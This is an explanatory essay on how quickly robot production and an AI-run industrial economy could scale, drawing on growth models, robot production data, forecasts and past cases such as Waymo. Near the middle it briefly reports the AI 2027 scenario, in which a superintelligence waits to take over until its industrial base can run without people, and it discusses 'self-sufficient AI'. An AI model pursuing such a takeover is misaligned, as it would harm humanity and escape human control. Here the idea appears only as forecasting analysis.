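Delays matter a lot in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, materials tied up in a two-year building project could otherwise have more than doubled. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He calculates that if half of all output went to people instead of new capacity, the economy would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods to people.

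He writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly matter, but in his own results it adds most of a year to the doubling time. His results better support the claim that a fall in cost would hardly matter. Making robots and computing free would shorten the doubling time by only about a month, because buildings, machinery and power stations take up most of the investment.

The estimate could also be too slow, since Binder assumes that production methods designed around people will remain in use. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that a mining company without human workers needs no lunches, management offices or driver's cabs. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder adds that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy, because there is little point in making a factory last 50 years if the economy will be a thousand times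 larger in ten.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

All these results are for an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. The United States produces too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to start growing that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift to the right mix while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level.

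Machinery and metal production could double within months because both are small compared with what a fast-growing economy would need. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries to grow, because they are already large and each addition takes a lot of equipment. If construction delays average half a year and half of output is reinvested, utilities take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 more years to double again.

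Breaking up existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most. Most of that capital either serves people's daily needs or, like housing, is useless for making robots.

If factories run around the clock, the number of robots would rise from near zero to about 20 million in roughly four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. These years are counted from when machines can do all the work and investors have begun to build, so they exclude any time spent perfecting robot hands or persuading investors.

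### How many robots do factories make now?

Robot makers are still a long way from those numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study from Epoch AI, estimated production in 2025 and how fast it had been growing since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
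| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has kept growing about as fast in 2026. International Data counted a more than fivefold rise in shipments in the first half of the year, which implies a doubling time of about five months. Denain and Rivière warn against projecting such a trend far ahead, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They consider the figures for four-legged robots more reliable, since inspection and security firms buy those to do a job.

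Wartime production is one guide to how fast manufacturing could grow if demand suddenly rose. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation in the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing, but the industry took four years to build. American and European production of artillery shells was flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and grew 1.7-fold a year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2.

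Robots that could do most manual work might attract even more money than a war does. But a robot company can't order car factories to make robots, the way wartime governments could order them to make tanks.

### Factories and gearboxes

The first delay is building new factories. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is achievable in China if cost doesn't matter, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months, so it saves much more time in the West than in China.

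Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. These figures are shaky because they are based on the humanoid maker Agility getting about 6,000 robots a year out of a factory that now makes 150 to 500.

The time needed to retool factories also limits how quickly improvements reach production. If AI finished a better design every two months and a factory took six months to retool, the factory could make only one design in three. Manufacturers could avoid some retooling by keeping the connections between parts standard, so that a new hand fits an old arm, and by making as many improvements as possible in software.

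Most parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. High-precision gearboxes, which the industry calls reducers, are the main exception. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, which are stronger. Suppliers make about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would cap production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. The real limit is lower, because other industries need reducers too.

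In the first half of 2026, humanoid makers produced robots at a rate of about 50,000 a year. If that rate kept doubling every six months, it would reach the cap set by current reducer output around the end of 2027. But reducer output will grow, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Making reducers requires micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times.

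Other parts would then run short. Today's supply of torque sensors and precise joint encoders would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, although Denain and Rivière suspect that public data understate the supply. Tesla's current design for a dexterous hand has about 50 actuators, and Denain and Rivière calculate that similar designs across the industry could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. A superintelligence could help by designing robots with fewer scarce parts, which would be quicker than building new gear factories.

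If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They assume that human engineers and workers run everything and that robots do not yet help significantly to build robots, so a superintelligence might do better. Binder regards his figure of 20 million robots after four years as broadly comparable. Both figures are tiny compared with the billions of people who do physical work, so by then robots could transform some industries but not replace most manual workers.

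### What making more robots teaches

More production should also make robots cheaper. On a learning curve where cost halves each time cumulative production doubles k times,

cost = c₀ × (N / N₀)^(−1/k)

where N is the number made so far and c₀ is the cost when that number was N₀. Davidson and Hadshar collected values of k between 1 and 2.5 for hardware industries, 2 and 10 for energy, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. They have no trustworthy data for robots.

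Suppose a humanoid costs $100,000 after makers have built 20,000 of them. By the time they have built 20 million, it would cost about $10,000 if the cost halves with every three doublings of cumulative production, and about $25,000 if halving takes five doublings. If the cost halved with every doubling, the robot would end up at about $100, less than the price of the metal in it. Learning curves flatten as cost approaches the price of materials, unless those become cheaper too.

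Davidson and Hadshar expect falling costs to speed up the loop as well. If robots and other machines became twice as easy to make, their numbers would grow twice as fast. If this happened after every three doublings, starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant doubling time.

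This assumes that everything in the loop gets cheaper, not just the robots. In Binder's model, free robots and computing barely speed up growth, so most of the acceleration would have to come from cheaper buildings, mines and power stations. Because industry has built those for over a century, their cumulative production takes far longer to double than that of humanoids. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest. Their extrapolation also becomes absurd if carried far enough, with the most aggressive curve giving a doubling time of less than a second after a billionfold rise in production.

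A larger fleet would also produce more data. In one year of continuous work, 100,000 robots would record 100,000 years of experience. This equals Goldberg's estimate of the data used to train a large vision-language model, though much of the robots' data would be repetitive. A larger fleet would also reveal rare faults sooner. If a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 hours of operation, a single robot would typically take more than a year to encounter it, while 10,000 robots would encounter it about once an hour.

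Faults that come with age, however, are harder to catch early, because a fast-growing fleet is mostly young. If the number of robots doubles every year, only an eighth of them are more than three years old. If a joint wore out in its fourth year, the manufacturer would not find out until the number of robots with that flaw had grown eightfold. Rapid production therefore makes the endurance tests described earlier more valuable, and a company that skips them to save three months could have to repair millions of robots.

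### What if machines can't do every job?

Binder and Forethought both assume that AI-run machines will eventually do every physical task in the loop. Existing robots can't do all of them, particularly those that need sensitive, durable fingers. Binder argues that the remaining tasks would slow growth less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He thinks AI would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

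The reply is much weaker if robots start out less capable. Production could grow fivefold if people still had to do a fifth of the work, but it could only double if they had to do half. Former office workers would also have to learn the jobs robots couldn't do and move to where the work is. Still, a fivefold increase would be enormous by historical standards.

Binder's model sets aside output to replace worn-out equipment, using official estimates of how long machines last. When Binder assumed that equipment wears out faster if it runs for longer, yearly growth at emergency rates fell by only about 2.5 percentage points. Robot hands could be a bigger problem, because official statistics for machinery do not cover them. Even at Zhang Zhengtao's lowest price for complex hands, replacing a pair every two months would cost about $170,000 a year, more than five times the price of Binder's whole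 robot. The loop therefore needs either much tougher hands or work that simple grippers can do.

Binder allows about one kilowatt of power per robot, so 100 million robots would use 100 gigawatts, the output of about 100 large nuclear reactors. The factories, mines and data centres supporting them would need far more. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and he accepts that burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. At today's costs, an economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years than one to double in size.

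Mining accounts for only about 1% of economic output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on growth. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper is harder to supply, because the average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times larger, the poorest ore in use would contain about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring and motors, though it would make them somewhat bulkier.

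One reader of Binder's series thinks advanced chips are a more likely bottleneck than metal, since chip factories are extremely complex and take years to build. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the necessary investment, so the industry can compensate for long waits by building more factories at once. He concedes that a shortage within a broader industry might not show up in his tables. His figures also depend on how much computing a robot worker needs. One server could replace about 130 workers if each robot needs as much computing as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, but Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that needing 1,000 times as much computing would slow growth considerably, though he doesn't expect that to last.

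Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion but not stop it, because any state that banned robot factories would see its neighbours grow richer. Even an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough unless it bound every other country. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely one is. Competition between states is a plausible reason to expect one, but the input-output tables contain no evidence about what governments will choose.

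Permits could cause serious delays even where governments welcomed the factories. In Binder's transition model, with half of output reinvested, utilities first double after 4.3 years if construction delays average six months, but after 5.8 years if they average a year.

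## What timetables do forecasters give, and how have past robots compared?

Binder's eight-year path to hundreds of millions of robots has no start date. Forecasters who give calendar dates also have to estimate when machines will be capable enough, and their answers differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. Some give a year for superintelligence, others for a certain number of robots, and others for an economy that could keep running without people.

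### The robots of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable. In the first of its scenario's two endings, the fictional leading company keeps racing and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive the usual regulations. The AI instructs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million new robots a month, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

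In the other ending, the company slows down to make its AI safer, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028. Work on robots starts two months earlier, with an AI that already beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task. American factories build about a million cars a month, so the company estimates that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and it expects a million a month by mid-year. By May, the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement, and they can enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

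A million robots a month is less remarkable than it sounds, because the total includes vehicles and assembly equipment, and many of the machines stay in one place on the factory floor. The world already makes nearly three million wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners.

The date for dexterity is much more ambitious. February to May is about 90 days, roughly the length of a single accelerated test of five years' wear on a joint. The new hands would have to be nearly right the first time, or go into production before anyone knew how long they would last. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that their AIs need far fewer physical tests than human engineers do, because they have excellent simulators and data from the large robot fleets that companies such as Tesla have built by 2027. Fleets that large by 2027 look doubtful, since Tesla had only begun producing its humanoid in late 2026.

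The scenario bases its estimate of factory conversion speed on the Second World War. Its guess is that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than people did then. If the same factor applied to the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière allow for converting a car plant today, the conversion would take five to nine weeks. The scenario cites as a precedent a data centre that Elon Musk reportedly built in about a tenth of the usual time, though with great scepticism about the figure. A data centre is also an easier case, because its builders install finished computers, while converting a factory to build robots means learning to make a new product.

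Co-author Eli Lifland puts little weight on the exact dates. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the host asked why the AI waits two years between becoming superintelligent and taking over. Lifland answered that it waits to make sure its industrial base can survive without people, but that the team had no strong view on how long this would take.

### How the dates have moved

The AI 2027 forecasters have since moved their estimates of when the AI will arrive both earlier and later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo had already changed his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 by publication, although he still considered 2027 the most likely year. His median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything later moved back to about 2030.

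Then his forecasts shortened again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) recorded in July 2026, his median for fully automating AI research was the end of 2028.

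Lifland expects a longer wait. Before the early 2026 update, his median for superintelligence was 2036. He thought the step from automated coder to superintelligence would probably take about two years, but gave it a one-in-five chance of taking more than ten.

All these revisions concern the AI. If the racing ending's one-year gap between superintelligence and a million robots a month still held, robot production would reach that rate in about 2037 on Lifland's median. It would do so in about 2031 if superintelligence came in 2030, the date AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives for a world where governments do not intervene.

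*AI 2040* describes a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The plan is a recommendation, but it implies that robots could take over most physical work without help from a superintelligence.

### AI that could survive without people

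Cotra and Lee disagree about the timing of a much more demanding milestone, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. To reach it, AI systems would need the mines, power stations, chip factories and robots to keep running and multiplying if every human died. In 2026 Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

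Robotics could advance very quickly without reaching this milestone. For example, a world with 100 million excellent robots would not reach it if chip factories still needed a few thousand human technicians to keep running. Cotra's ten-year forecast also includes a route that largely bypasses robots, in which a superintelligence invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Lee and Cotra also discuss an easier milestone, in which people with cameras and earpieces do whatever physical work the robots can't. Lee thinks this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. Lee's estimate is higher because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work needs that person to be in Chile.

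Lee's timetable is long because of hardware rather than AI. Cotra notes that Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He thinks the bodies will take longer, and that once there is a prototype as capable as a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion affordable robots.

That second estimate is close to what the optimists' own growth rates imply. If humanoid production started at its 2026 rate of about 50,000 a year and doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million after about 11 years and a billion after about 14. Most of Lee's 50 years must therefore come from waiting for a good enough prototype and automating everything else that AI depends on. A superintelligence could speed up the invention of the prototype more than any other step.

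### Forecasts for the next few years

Financial forecasts are more modest. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects annual humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, nearly doubling every year. The 2026 figure already looks high, because reaching it would require more than two and a half times as many shipments in the second half of the year as International Data counted in the first.

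Denain and Rivière calculate that the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031 if production kept growing at its recent pace, though they consider this projection much more speculative than those for other robots.

In *Laborers and Movers*, the forecasting platform Metaculus collects predictions of how employment in those occupations will change from its 2025 level by 2027, 2030 and 2035. The professional forecasters who comment there disagree. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and have immature perception and dexterity. Another forecaster expects near-term effects. Yann Riviere points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. At one robot per job, it would take nearly six years of shipments at the rate Bank of America expects for 2030.

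| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slower ending | Robots with human dexterity for most movements | May 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, racing ending | A million new robots of all kinds a month | End of 2028 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids shipped in a year | 2030 |
| Lifland | Superintelligence | 2036 (median) |
| Cotra | AI that could survive without people | More likely than not by about 2036 |
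| Lee | AI that could survive without people | About 2076 (median) |

Most of these dates are compatible. Superintelligence could arrive in 2036 and produce superb robots by 2040, and AI could still depend on human technicians for decades afterwards.

### What Moravec expected by 2010

Earlier robot forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that experts in the 1950s expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. He predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people and about as clever as lizards would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, and that by 2040 there would be a freely moving machine with human intellect.

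He based these dates on computing power. The human retina detects edges and movement about ten million times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching a retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuitry, which gives roughly 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

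Moravec thought a ten-thousandth of this would be enough to guide a useful robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings, and a home computer in 2008 already had that much computing power. By his own reckoning, slow computers can't explain why the robot he predicted for 2010 never appeared. He also thought robot arms were already good enough for manual work and only the brain was missing. Aschenbrenner and Cotra now hold a similar view, so his mistake should make their argument a little less convincing.

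Some of the chores he listed did go to robots, but to small specialised ones such as vacuum cleaners. He also got the order wrong. He expected robots to progress from the mind of a lizard to that of a mouse, a monkey and finally a person, but AI was proving new mathematical theorems before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar room.

Moravec's explanation of why earlier robots failed to sell has held up better. Some vehicles that carried materials around factories followed wires under the floor, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. Later ones needed no wires, but specialists had to program every route, and most buyers lost interest when they learned what that cost. Customers also rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec estimated that a robot had to run for six months without trouble before customers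 would forgive a fault.

### From Navlab to Waymo

Driverless cars show how long the final stage of development can take. In October 1995, Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the way. In 2005, several cars completed a 132-mile desert course without drivers, and in 2007 several drove themselves for half a day in city traffic conditions. A reader of Moravec's article could reasonably have expected driverless taxis within a few years.

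Waymo, the leading American operator, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. But that same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

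Lee once wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. They have spread slowly, even though they have a much easier job, travel at only four miles an hour, and needed no major technical breakthrough that he knows of.

### Which delays would a superintelligence remove?

Greater intelligence should help most with rare failures. Moravec explains that engineers made the most reliable robots by fixing the most common fault, running the machine until a rarer one appeared, and fixing that. Each round takes longer because the next fault is slower to appear. Lee says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. A superintelligent driver could understand what a row of police cars meant without having seen a closed freeway before. It could eliminate many errors of judgement this way,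 but it would still have to wait to find out how a new bearing wears out.

Repair costs would probably fall but not vanish. Lee imagines a humanoid that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor grinds down. If each repair cost $500, the owner would pay $26,000 a year, well above the $17,000 that Bank of America expects the parts of a Chinese humanoid to cost in 2030. A superintelligence could design an elbow that another robot could replace in minutes, but somebody would still have to make and deliver the spare parts.

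Safety approval depends on evidence as well as politics. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take three years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars would take less than four months, but a regulator may not allow the larger fleet before seeing the evidence. A superintelligence could make a much better case from simulations and near misses, if officials were willing to accept it.

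In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules for robot factories because each side fears falling behind the other. But in the racing ending, American approval of new medicines is still painfully slow, though faster than ever. In the slower ending, most of the public wants AI development to stop, so a superintelligence could also provoke stricter rules. Robots in fenced-off factories would avoid much of this regulation because they don't operate on public roads or in people's homes.

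Lack of capital would be a much smaller obstacle. The company in the scenario is worth $10 trillion and can buy its car factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Investors were far more cautious about funding Starship and the early makers of factory vehicles, because the profits were small. But the company would still have to wait for new machine tools to be built.

Cotra and Lee disagree more sharply about tacit knowledge, the skills workers have but never write down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently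 general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

Lee's example is a fair test of self-sufficient AI, but it is too harsh for the early years of a robot boom, when the experts would still be at work. An AI could watch them, question them and record what they did. If they were willing to teach their replacements, the AI should learn their skills in much less time than the decades it would take to rediscover them.

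Weak demand is the hardest of these causes to judge. Lee observes that for most tasks a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person sets the parts beside it. More capable robots would be worth buying for many more jobs. But if AI also displaced millions of office workers, wages for manual work might fall, and robots would have to be cheaper to compete. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, displaced workers earn enormous salaries building the new factories.

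### Does the record apply to a superintelligence?

Optimists can argue that every delay in this history involved unintelligent machines and a limited number of human designers. Moravec's factory vehicles needed expensive programmers because they could not work out their own routes. Most of the 31 years since Navlab V's trip went into making cars drive well enough, and a superintelligence might have done that work in a small fraction of the time. All these companies also operated in peacetime on ordinary budgets, and wartime production shows that factories can expand much faster when a country makes it a priority.

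Sceptics can point to robots that spread slowly even after they worked. Lee thinks Waymo's technology basically works now, but that the company still needs years to build enough cars and win approval before most taxis are driverless. Starship's robots also spread slowly, though they were simple and already useful. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the general sceptical view, in which limited computing power slows AI research, while factory construction and regulation slow automation. Each advance in AI therefore automates only a little more of the economy, including the chip factories that further advances need, and the whole process takes decades.

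In the scenario, better algorithms ease the shortage of computing power. For factories and regulation, the scenario relies on the special economic zones and the fivefold faster conversion, but there is much less evidence in it for these.

Nothing comparable to a superintelligence has ever tried to make a robot work, so the record is a poor guide to how long it would take. The record is more useful for estimating how quickly working robots spread, although Starship and Waymo expanded under ordinary incentives. If superintelligent management cut Lee's 10 to 20 years of scaling up by a factor of five, it would take two to four years. Even at four years, humanoid production would have to double about every four months from its 2026 level until there were 100 million robots, which is faster than the industry grew in early 2026, when it was still tiny.
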